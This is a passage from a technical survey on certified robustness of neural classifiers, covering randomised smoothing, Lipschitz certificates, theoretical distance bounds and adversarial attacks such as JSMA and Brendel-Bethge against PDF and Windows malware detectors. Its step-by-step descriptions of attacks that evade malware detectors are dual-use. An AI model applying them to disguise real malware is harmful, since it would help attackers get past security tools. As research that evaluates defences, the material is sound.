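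A competition result is weaker evidence than a proof. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They reject a claim of safety only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a mistaken proof that nobody refutes still earns points. One tool, SobolBox, which came last, samples inputs and can report a property as safe without proving it.

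At the 2026 competition in Lisbon, the organisers again ran every tool on standard hardware and compared the tools' speed and the size of network they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. It works for any network because it doesn't require analysing the weights. With Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the two largest vote shares and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

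Brau and colleagues show that this is a form of Lipschitz certificate. When the input moves a little, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote shares cannot change abruptly. For any network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The difference between two classes' Φ⁻¹ values therefore falls by at most 2/σ per unit, so dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the radius.

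The formula uses the true vote shares, which would take infinitely many noisy copies to measure exactly. The certificate instead uses a lower limit for p_A that holds with a stated confidence. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network puts all of 1,000 noisy copies in the same class. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 99.31 per cent. All other classes together then have at most 0.69 per cent, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies were in the same class, the radius would be 1.91. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of using a lower limit that is above the true share.

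The radius applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network. Suppose a network takes a single number as input and outputs +1 everywhere except in an interval of width 0.01, right next to the point being classified. The distance from that point to the network's boundary is almost zero. With σ = 0.5, at most 0.8 per cent of the noisy copies of any input fall in that interval, so the smoothed classifier outputs +1 everywhere and has no boundary. To benefit from the guarantee, a designer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times on every input.

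### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | Effect on the network | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | Lower bound on the distance | Needs special layers and training for useful radii | One run |
| Signed-distance classifier | Exact ℓ2 distance near the boundary | Needs special layers and training | One run |
| Curvature certificate | Lower bound, sometimes also an upper bound | None for smooth networks, but training for low curvature helps | One run and the gradients |
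| Path along the gradient | Distance to within a factor ρ, in a band of unknown width | None | About 17 runs per class |
| Exact search or mixed-integer program | Exact distance | None for ReLU networks | Seconds for 40 neurons, exponential in the worst case |
| Relaxed verification | Proof for a given radius, or no answer | None | Varies with the network and the relaxation |
| Randomised smoothing | Lower bound with a stated confidence | Replaces it with a majority vote | Often thousands of runs |

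For a network that is already in use, exact or relaxed verification fits best, because its result applies to that network. Verification cannot increase the distance to the boundary, so if the boundary is 0.07 away, even a perfect verifier can certify no more than 0.07. A designer who can train a new network has reason to prefer one with a Lipschitz constant of 1, because certificates then take very little computation after training. All the deterministic proofs assume exact arithmetic unless they allow for rounding, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that rounding can make a certificate false.

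### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the proven lower bound on robust accuracy. Among networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the strongest recent results come from BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) and LipNeXt. The table gives percentages reported by Hu and colleagues for ℓ2 changes to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Training for both networks included additional computer-generated images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but not for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

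| Data set | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

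These radii are small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each colour value by about two thirds of one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has 7.5 times as many parameters as BRONet, and its accuracy advantage shrinks from 5.5 points on unaltered images to 1.3 points at the largest radius.

On the full ImageNet dataset, the largest LipNeXt network, with 2 billion parameters, reaches 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 57.0 per cent clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3 points over earlier work. However, their table also lists a BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with extra images, at 40.7 per cent, half a point lower.

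The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier network. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for this radius, and its clean accuracy is only 41.0 per cent. A user who wants larger guaranteed distances therefore has to accept a less accurate network.

Larger networks and more training data both raise certified accuracy, but they have to grow a lot to do so. Making LipNeXt four times as wide, which takes about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

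## How far from a boundary can inputs lie in high dimension?

Certificates and exact searches give the distance from an input to one network's decision boundary. Other results limit this distance for whole families of classifiers, and depend mainly on n, the number of entries in the input. As n grows, the typical ℓ1 distance to the boundary can grow like √n, but the ℓ1 size of the input grows like n, so an attacker has to change a smaller share of the input.

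### The ceiling for a single neuron

For a neuron with threshold 0 and uniform inputs of ±1, equal weights give the largest possible average ℓ1 distance. When the largest weight is 1, the average distance is at most |ĥ₁| + … + |ĥₙ|, as in the proof for stabilisation. This sum is the average of h(x)(±x₁ ± … ± xₙ), where each sign matches that of ĥ_i, so it is at most the average of |±x₁ ± … ± xₙ|. The signs don't change that average, because every x_i is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average distance is therefore at most the average of |x₁ + … + xₙ|, which is about √(2n/π).

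For the malware data sets that Raviv and colleagues used, the upper bound is 9.3 for PDFRate, which has 135 features, and 24.7 for Hidost, which has 961. Every input has ℓ1 norm n, so these distances are 6.9 and 2.6 per cent of the input's norm. An attacker who can only flip features needs 5.1 flips on average for PDFRate and 12.9 for Hidost.

A threshold other than zero can raise the average distance above this ceiling, but not the average for the smaller class. With 961 equally weighted features and a threshold that gives 5 per cent of inputs the decision +1, the average distance rises to about 52, but inputs in the smaller class are on average only 13 from the boundary. If +1 means "malicious", the smaller class contains the files that an attacker wants to disguise.

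In ℓ2, the average distance for a neuron with threshold 0 is at most 1 for any number of features n. The input's ℓ2 norm is √n, so the relative distance again shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Wide networks with random weights

De Palma and colleagues proved a lower bound for deep ReLU networks with random weights and infinitely wide layers. The networks can combine fully connected layers, convolutions, skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one) and pooling (which adds up neighbouring pixels). Each network has a single output φ(x), and its sign is the decision. For any input x₀ chosen in advance and any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no decision boundary lies within an ℓ1 distance of

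r = δ√π · ‖x₀‖₂ / (M · (12√(ln 4n) + 8 ln n · √(ln 2n) + 2√π)).

M depends on how much the network shrinks the image before its final fully connected layers. M is 1 if the network keeps the full resolution and 4 if it halves the height and width twice.

If the entries of x₀ have size around 1, ‖x₀‖₂ is about √n, so r grows like √n apart from the logarithms. Converting between norms then gives a distance of at least constant order in ℓ2 and at least order 1/√n in ℓ∞, again up to logarithms. Relative to the size of the input, the distance is at least of order 1/√n in every ℓp norm, with the same caveat.

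The formula describes how the distance grows, but gives very small radii. For 3,072 entries of ±1, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, r is 0.021, about a fiftieth of the distance needed to erase one feature. De Palma and colleagues point out the constants are not sharp.

Their proof compares the output at x₀ with how far the output can fall nearby:

1. As the layers become infinitely wide, the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process.
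2. The standard deviation of φ(x₀) is at least C‖x₀‖₂ for some constant C, so the output is rarely close to zero.
3. The difference between the outputs at inputs x and y has a standard deviation of at most MC‖x − y‖₂, so nearby inputs have similar outputs.
4. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected largest fall in φ within ℓ1 distance r of x₀. The bound depends on how many small Euclidean balls it takes to cover this region. An ℓ1 ball reaches far only along the axes, so relatively few balls cover it, and the expected fall is at most MCr times logarithmic factors.
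5. The Borell–TIS inequality shows that the actual fall is rarely much larger than expected. A boundary is therefore likely to lie within r only if φ(x₀) happens to be about that small, and the probability of this is at most r·M/‖x₀‖₂ times logarithmic factors.

An attacker who does not know the weights has to move the input much further. In any direction chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is no boundary within an ℓ2 distance of πδ‖x₀‖₂/(2M + π). With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, that distance is about 3 per cent of the input's ℓ2 norm, however large n is.

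The theorem requires independent Gaussian weights, infinite width, and an input chosen without reference to the weights. It also covers networks trained by Bayesian inference, but only if the true labels come from a random network of the same design. Ordinary training can break the guarantee. For example, a network that has memorised two almost identical images with different labels must have a boundary between them.

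In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved that random ReLU networks with one hidden layer have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of order √n with high probability, for almost any finite width. With zero biases and many neurons, the output at an input of ±1 entries is typically also of order √n. Dividing the output by the Lipschitz constant again gives an ℓ2 distance of at least constant order, this time without logarithms. For deeper networks, their upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant differ by a factor that grows exponentially with depth but only slowly with width. They also survey proofs that random networks have small adversarial changes at a given input, so there is little room to improve the lower bound on distance.

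### Flips in random networks

For binary inputs, an earlier theorem gives more informative numbers. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, showed that the smallest number of flips that changes a wide random ReLU network's decision is on average at least about

√(n / (2π ln n)).

This average is 2.1 flips for 135 features and 4.7 for 961, less than half the average for a neuron with equal weights. A single neuron with random Gaussian weights and threshold 0 has the same average for large n, so extra random layers need not bring the boundary closer. For activation functions other than ReLU, the average grows with n at the same rate, but the constant factor can shrink exponentially as layers are added.

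In simulations, it takes about n/3 random flips to change the decision. With n = 784 features, that is about 260 flips, compared with 4.3 if an attacker chooses them. Tests with random noise can therefore make a network look far safer than it is.

The experiments used networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input. The measured constant was 0.405, within 1.5 per cent of the predicted 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An exhaustive search on smaller networks showed that the distance varies between inputs. With 150 features, one flip changed the decision for 29 per cent of inputs, while 15 per cent needed five or more.

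### What training does to the distance

The 2018 paper also reports tests on 400 such networks trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, with each image converted to 784 binary pixels. The networks classified 98.8 per cent of test images correctly. For random pixel patterns, the distance to the boundary stayed close to the 4.33 flips predicted for untrained networks, while real digits were further away. In another test with 20 networks, correctly classified test images were 10.5 flips away on average and misclassified ones 2.3. The search flipped the most influential pixel at each step, so the true distances may be slightly smaller.

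An average over uniformly random inputs, like the one Fourier stabilisation maximises, would not reflect most of this improvement, because nearly all such inputs look like noise.

In 2021 De Palma and colleagues tested a small residual network, which has skip connections, on ordinary images. They first attacked 200 untrained random networks for each input size n, using ten random images. The median distances grew like √n in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and shrank like 1/√n in ℓ∞, as predicted. They then trained 250 networks on each of two tasks and used attacks to measure ℓ1 distances. The tasks were to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10.

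| Data | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Effect of training on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.4% | Little change for real digits, a decrease for random images |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 82.5% | A decrease by roughly half an order of magnitude, for real and random images |

Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three. De Palma and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the difference. MNIST digits all have the same plain background and fill the image in a similar way, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, as the 16-point gap in accuracy shows, and may have relied on patterns that resemble noise. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

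The share of random images that lie within a given distance of a boundary grew in proportion to that distance, except among the most distant images. This matches the theorem, in which r is proportional to δ. Moving an image by a tenth of the median distance can therefore change the decision on about one random image in twenty.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

For uniform binary inputs, Diochnos and colleagues proved upper limits on the number of bit flips needed to turn an input into one that a classifier gets wrong. The limits apply to any classifier that already makes some errors, however it is trained, not only to random networks, which might be poor at keeping inputs away from the boundary.

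Their proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets that grow most slowly when we add everything within a few flips of them. On binary inputs, these sets are Hamming balls, which contain all the inputs within a certain number of flips of a central one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. The errors are hardest to reach if they form a Hamming ball, for example all inputs with unusually few entries of +1. The number of +1 entries has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so the edge of this ball is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Half of all inputs are therefore within 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n, flips of an error. In general, raising the error rate from μ to μ′ takes at most about

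(√n/2) · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))

flips for large n. With 961 features, 36 flips are enough to raise the error rate from 1 to 50 per cent. If the original error rate is only 0.1 per cent, 48 flips are enough, and if it is one in a million, 74. Better accuracy therefore increases the limit only slowly.

Diochnos and colleagues also bound the average number of flips to the nearest error, again at 1.17√n for an error rate of 1 per cent and large n. (The printed formula for this average lacks a minus sign before Φ⁻¹(μ)/2 and would give a negative distance.)

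If we apply the isoperimetric inequality to the set of inputs in one class instead of the set of errors, it limits the distance to the decision boundary without any assumption about errors. If n is odd, a Hamming ball containing exactly half of the inputs is one class of a majority vote. So among all classifiers that put half the inputs in each class, including networks of any depth, a majority vote has the highest average number of flips needed to change the class. With 961 features, this maximum is 12.9 flips. Flipping a feature changes it by 2, so the average ℓ1 distance for any such classifier is at most 25.7. A stabilised neuron with threshold 0 reaches 24.7.

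Other researchers have proved similar limits for other inputs. According to Diochnos and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues studied inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and assumed a constant error rate. Fawzi and colleagues studied Gaussian inputs and changes in the classifier's decision, whether or not those changes were errors. According to *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that for any sufficiently concentrated distribution, a small change to inputs can cause many errors if the classifier is already wrong on at least 1 per cent of them. A distribution is concentrated if most of its inputs lie close to any set that contains a fair share of them.

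De Palma and colleagues summarise these results, together with one by Shafahi and colleagues, as an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, of order 1/√n times the size of the input, whenever the error rate is not zero. They call 1/√n the universal scaling because their own lower bound has the same order. The upper limit cannot hold for every classifier in ℓ∞, because a classifier that copies a single binary feature has an ℓ∞ distance of 1 for every input, which equals the ℓ∞ size of the input.

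### Which data meet the conditions

Real data sets generally do not meet the conditions exactly. Diochnos and colleagues state that their results do not cover distributions of images or voices. Malware features are not uniform either, and dependence between features can remove the limit. For example, suppose half of all files have +1 for all 961 features and the other half have −1. A classifier that gives each feature an equal vote then has every file at an ℓ1 distance of 961 from its boundary, compared with an average of 24.7 when the features are independent and uniform.

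Researchers have therefore tried to measure how concentrated real images are. They look for a set of images that is as large as a realistic error region but has few other images close to it. If such a set exists, concentration does not rule out a robust classifier with that error rate. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* searched for such sets in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a large gap between the limit set by concentration and the robustness of the best networks. Prescott and colleagues improved the search by using half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. They found that concentration allows a robust accuracy above 93.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The ℓ∞ network of Jiang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 36.3 per cent for changes of this size, and concentration cannot explain most of the difference.

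A half-space chosen for its position may not resemble the errors of a real classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also requires the errors to fall on images whose labels are about as uncertain as those of the images the best classifiers get wrong. This requirement lowered the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested, whereas concentration alone allowed up to 90 per cent. Ambiguous images may therefore explain some of the remaining gap.

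### Class stability

The average distance to the boundary can also measure the robustness of any classifier on any data. *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) calls this measure class stability and introduces it because the Lipschitz constant is unsuitable for a classifier's decisions. The decisions jump from one class to another at the boundary, so their Lipschitz constant is infinite. If a gap separates the classes, the constant is finite but depends on how we number them. Numbering two classes 0 and 1,000 instead of 0 and 1 makes it a thousand times larger without moving the boundary.

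Liu and Hansen define class stability as the integral, over a bounded region of inputs, of the distance to the nearest point with a different class. They treat everything outside the region as a separate class, so the region's edge also counts as a boundary. If a classifier outputs the sign of x for inputs x between −1 and 1, the distance at x is the smaller of |x| and 1 − |x|. The class stability is then 0.5, but it would be 1 if the edges did not count.

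They proved two theorems about whether neural networks can match a given classification rule f and its stability:

- For any ε > 0, a network with one hidden layer agrees with f at every point of a bounded region that is more than ε from f's boundary. A deep network of limited width can do the same.
- Some network has a class stability at most ε below that of f, differs from f only on a set of arbitrarily small volume, and classifies any chosen finite list of points correctly, provided none of them lies on f's boundary.

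Neural networks as a class are therefore not inherently unstable. The theorems do not bound the size of the network or show how to find it, and Liu and Hansen warn that a network can exist even when no algorithm can compute it to the required accuracy. Concentration also still applies. If f itself has inputs close to its boundary, an accurate network may have them too.

### How many parameters a stable network needs

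von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, connect class stability to the size of the network. They define it as the expected ℓ2 distance to the boundary over the data distribution. In their results, n is the number of training examples, d the number of input entries and p roughly the number of parameters. (More precisely, p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers that the network can represent.) They build on a law of robustness that Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 for networks with smooth outputs, and extend it to classifiers, whose decisions jump.

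The theorem has two main conditions. The first is isoperimetry, which requires any function with Lipschitz constant L to stay close to its mean on most inputs. The probability that such a function differs from its mean by t or more must be at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this with c = d. The second is that even the best available classifier has an error rate R* of at least some ε > 0, for example because some labels are wrong.

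Suppose that p is at least n and that n is large enough. Then with high probability, every classifier whose error rate on the training examples is at most R* − ε has a class stability below

max{ (3K/ε)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(6K/ε)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. Such a classifier fits the training data better than any available classifier can fit new data, so it has memorised some of the noise. With standard Gaussian inputs, the first term is (3K/ε)√(p/n). If p is about n, the stability is at most a constant, while the inputs themselves have a length of about √d. Stability comparable to √d would take about nd parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million.

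However, isoperimetry limits stability regardless of the number of parameters. The signed distance to the boundary changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so isoperimetry keeps it close to its mean. If half of the inputs lie on each side, that mean must be close to zero, and the average distance cannot exceed about 3.4√(c/d). For standard Gaussian inputs, this limit is 3.4, far below √d. The limit is of the same order as the second term in the maximum, which does not contain p. For balanced classes, extra parameters can therefore greatly affect stability only if the data form several separate clusters, for example one for each class. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures, but they state the theorem for a single isoperimetric distribution.

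The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with nd parameters may still have inputs close to its boundary. Geuchen and colleagues make the same point about Bubeck and Sellke's law, and add that the law does not apply to networks that fit the training data less closely.

For networks with continuously adjustable weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar result about the average of |g(x)|/L over inputs, where g is the score whose sign gives the decision and L is the Lipschitz constant of g. Since |g(x)|/L is the Lipschitz certificate at x, this average cannot exceed the class stability. The network again needs about nd parameters for the average to be large.

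### Testing the law on trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each with 128 to 2,048 neurons, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99 per cent of the training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, both class stability and the average certificate rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy, which was only around 50 per cent. Class stability also rose with width in convolutional networks and, on MNIST, in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

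The CIFAR-10 results do not test the threshold of nd parameters. The largest eight-layer network had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, and stability had already levelled off. On MNIST, nd is 47 million, and additional networks with layers of 16,384 neurons had about 1.9 billion parameters, far more than nd.

Stability was expected to rise with width, but among the narrowest eight-layer MNIST networks it initially fell. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the widest needed only two, and further training keeps moving the boundary away from the inputs. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

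Von Berg and colleagues measured distances with several ℓ2 attacks of size up to 2. The attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of images, and they assigned a distance of 2 to each remaining image. They call the averages conservative lower bounds, but attacks cannot give lower bounds on distance, so the true averages could be lower.

Von Berg and colleagues also varied the spread of artificial 784-dimensional Gaussian data. When the spread was small, stability rose with network width and then levelled off, as it did on CIFAR-10. When the spread was large, which also made the isoperimetric constant c large, stability did not rise steadily and fell for the widest networks. The benefit of extra parameters may therefore depend on how concentrated the data are, but the researchers say that confirming this would require testing more widths and more complex data sets.

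## What do adversarial attacks show about the claimed distances?

An adversarial attack can disprove a claimed distance by finding a change to the input that is smaller than the certified radius and alters the network's decision. Anyone can verify this result, however the attack found it, by measuring the change and running the network on the altered input. If the attack fails, the certificate may still be false.

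Certificates from randomised smoothing need a different test, because each has a small stated chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, a tester should expect at most about one false certificate among 1,000 certified images. One successful attack is therefore consistent with the method, while ten would be strong evidence of a mistake.

### What to measure for an average distance

The theorem behind Fourier stabilisation concerns an average, so no single altered input can refute it. For a single neuron, a tester does not need an attack, because a formula gives the exact distance. The tester draws random binary inputs, calculates each one's distance before and after stabilisation, and compares the averages. For a stabilised neuron with 961 inputs and threshold 0, a sample of 10,000 random inputs estimates the average distance, 24.7, to within about 0.4 with 95 per cent confidence.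 Since the theorem has a proof, this measurement tests the code, for example whether the programmer rescaled the threshold along with the weights.

There is no formula or theorem for the distance at the level of the whole network. The average size of the changes that attacks find is only an upper limit on the average distance. If this figure rises from 4 before stabilisation to 9 afterwards, the true average could still have fallen from 4 to 3 while the attack became less effective. To prove an improvement, a tester needs an upper limit for the original network, which an attack can supply, and a lower limit for the stabilised one, which requires a certificate or an exact calculation.

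The same applies to robust accuracy, which Raviv and colleagues measured in their 2021 experiments using two attacks that search in very different ways.

### JSMA: flipping one feature at a time

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attacker knows the network's weights and chooses a target class, such as "harmless". The attack then works as follows:

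1. Calculate how fast each class's output would change if each feature increased slightly. These rates make up the Jacobian matrix.
2. Give each feature a score. If increasing the feature would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the size of one rate times the size of the other.
3. Change the feature with the highest score by a fixed amount.
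4. Return to step 1, and stop when the network outputs the target class or the total change reaches a limit.

A matching score covers features that the attacker should decrease. For features coded as ±1, each step is a flip. With two classes whose outputs add up to 1, one class gains exactly what the other loses, so the attack flips the feature with the largest rate of change in the direction that helps the attacker. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), Grosse and colleagues adapted the method to binary features of Android malware, with restrictions that preserve the program's malicious function.

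JSMA never plans more than one flip ahead, so it can miss a shorter route. Suppose a detector calls a file malicious as long as

3.5 − 2a − b − c − 2·ReLU(b + c − 1)

is positive. Here a, b and c stand for three features, with 0 for the original value and 1 for a flipped one. JSMA flips the first feature, which has the largest rate, and the expression falls from 3.5 to 1.5. Flipping the second lowers it to 0.5, and only the third flip makes it negative. Flipping just the second and third features would have given −0.5. If the tester allows two flips, JSMA fails and the file wrongly counts as robust.

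### Brendel–Bethge: moving along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, approach the input from the other side of the boundary. Their attack exists for several norms, and Raviv and colleagues used the ℓ1 version:

1. Choose a starting point that the network already classifies differently, such as the nearest example of another class. It can be far from the original input.
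2. Search the straight line between the two points by repeated halving, up to ten times, to find a point on the decision boundary.
3. Calculate the gradient of the difference between the class scores at that point. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows which way the boundary runs.
4. Treat the boundary as flat nearby. Among all short steps that stay on it and keep every feature within its permitted range, take the one that ends closest to the original input.
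5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The method's main setting is the trust region, a limit on step length that keeps each step within an area where treating the boundary as flat is reasonable.

In the three-feature example, the attack could start with all features flipped. The line search reaches the boundary where a, b and c are each about 0.69, a total of 2.06 flips. Moving along the boundary then lowers a to zero and raises b and c to a total of 1.83. A full flip has ℓ1 size 2, so the distance is 3.67, the exact minimum. Rounding b and c up to 1 gives the pair of flips that JSMA missed.

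The difference can be large on real networks. In tests by Brendel and colleagues on five image classifiers, most of them defended, JSMA needed median ℓ1 changes between 2.5 and about 37 times as large as the other attack did. High robust accuracy under JSMA alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The Brendel–Bethge attack was built for pixel values, so it can end at values between −1 and +1. A PDF file either contains a given path or does not, so testers have to state whether they count in-between values.

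### The 2021 experiments

Raviv and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two collections of PDF files, PDFRate and Hidost, and on a hate-speech data set. They measured robust accuracy against input changes of ℓ1 size up to ε, before and after stabilising first-layer neurons chosen by GMB or its variant.

| Data set | Features | Setting | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
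| PDFRate | 135 | Brendel–Bethge attack, ε = 10 | near 0 | 70% |
| Hidost | 961 | Ordinary training | near 0 | 60% |
| Hidost | 961 | Adversarial training, ε = 24 | about 20% | 80% |

The stabilised PDFRate network kept a clean accuracy of 98 per cent. On the hate-speech data, with 200 features, stabilisation had little effect. It also helped ReLU networks less than the sigmoid networks in the main experiments.

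A budget of ε = 10 allows five flips, or 3.7 per cent of PDFRate's features, and ε = 24 allows twelve, or 1.2 per cent of Hidost's. The attacks give upper limits on robust accuracy, so the figures near zero show conclusively that the original networks were easy to fool. The figures after stabilisation are inconclusive, since the stabilised PDFRate network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent.

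The theorem cannot explain the size of these figures, because it concerns uniformly random inputs. Among classifiers that put half of all binary inputs in each class, a majority vote also has the largest share of inputs that withstand any given number of flips. Under a majority vote, 39 per cent of uniformly random inputs withstand five flips when there are 135 features, and 44 per cent withstand twelve when there are 961. The measured 70 and 80 per cent are well above these limits. Real files may lie much further from the boundary than random inputs do, the attacks may have missed closer boundary points, or both.

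The result after adversarial training is the most useful in practice, since adversarial training is a standard defence and stabilisation appears to add to it. It is also harder to interpret, because adversarial training can make a network resistant to the attacks used in training while leaving it vulnerable to others. The 80 per cent figure therefore especially needs checking with new attacks.

Raviv and colleagues did not test an attack designed for their defence. Such an attack would use what the attacker knows about stabilised neurons, including that many of them produce outputs very close to the extremes of their range.

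### When the gradient disappears

Both attacks rely on gradients, and stabilisation can make gradients vanish. The slope of a logistic neuron is s(1 − s), where s is its output. For a stabilised neuron with 961 weights of ±1 and a weighted sum of 24.7, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output rounds to exactly 1 once the sum exceeds about 17.3, so the calculated slope is zero. With threshold 0, this happens on 28 per cent of uniform inputs. Before stabilisation, most weights are smaller, so the sums are usually smaller and the slopes larger.

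If all the relevant neurons have zero slope, JSMA gives every feature a score of zero and the attack has no basis for choosing one. The Brendel–Bethge attack is less prone to this problem because it stays at the network's decision boundary, where gradients are more likely to be reliable. But a point on that boundary can be far from the boundaries of many individual neurons, which are then still saturated, meaning stuck near an extreme output.

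Researchers have mistaken this effect for robustness before. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed training networks so that their neurons saturate. In most cases, its saturated sigmoid network withstood an attack that took up to 1,000 gradient-based steps. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks on images and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. For 97.9 per cent of the images, every entry of the computed gradient was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged.

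They then calculated the gradient with less steep sigmoids and tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | Attack with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98 | 2.5 | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7 | 0.2 | not needed |
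| ReLU, saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

With corrected gradients, the saturated sigmoid network was no more robust than the ordinary one. The same correction would work on a stabilised network. Dividing the first layer's weighted sums by 20 when calculating gradients raises the slope in the example from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.17.

The smaller gains for ReLU networks do not show whether saturation hid gradients in 2021, because they would be expected either way. Stabilisation should work better for sigmoid networks, since distance to the hyperplane does not protect an active ReLU neuron. Saturation would also hide gradients mainly in sigmoid networks.

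Saturation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Stabilisation reduces the influence of a neuron's largest weight relative to the rest. If the original network depends on a few features, a few flips can easily defeat it, and the stabilised network may well need more. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from this effect and how much from weaker attacks.

### Altered features and working files

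The number of altered features can overstate or understate the difficulty of a real attack, so recent tests count working files separately. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), a study of malware detectors that use quantum circuits, notes that attacks on features do not produce executable malware, and reports separate success rates for attacks restricted to valid changes to the program. Adversarial training sharply reduced both rates, but an attack that combines several methods in sequence still succeeded 34 per cent of the time on average. *Q-MALDetect* concludes that defences should also be tested against attackers who change actual programs and adapt to the defence.

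*EXE-Bench* (2026) ranks detectors of Windows malware by attacking the programs themselves. It measures an attack by how much material the attacker adds to a file, up to several megabytes, rather than by how many features change. The most robust detector used decision trees on extracted features. A neural network that reads only 100 kilobytes of each file scored almost as well, and a network that treats the file as an image failed against even the weakest attacks. These results offer some support for detectors like those of Raviv and colleagues, which also use extracted features, but *EXE-Bench* did not test stabilisation.

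### Newer attacks on binary features

A fixed-budget attack looks for any change within a given size that alters the decision. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that does so, which makes it better suited to estimating distances. For binary features, the natural measure is the number of altered features, often called the ℓ0 norm. (It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its ℓ0 size.)

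Counting altered features gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow, since the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

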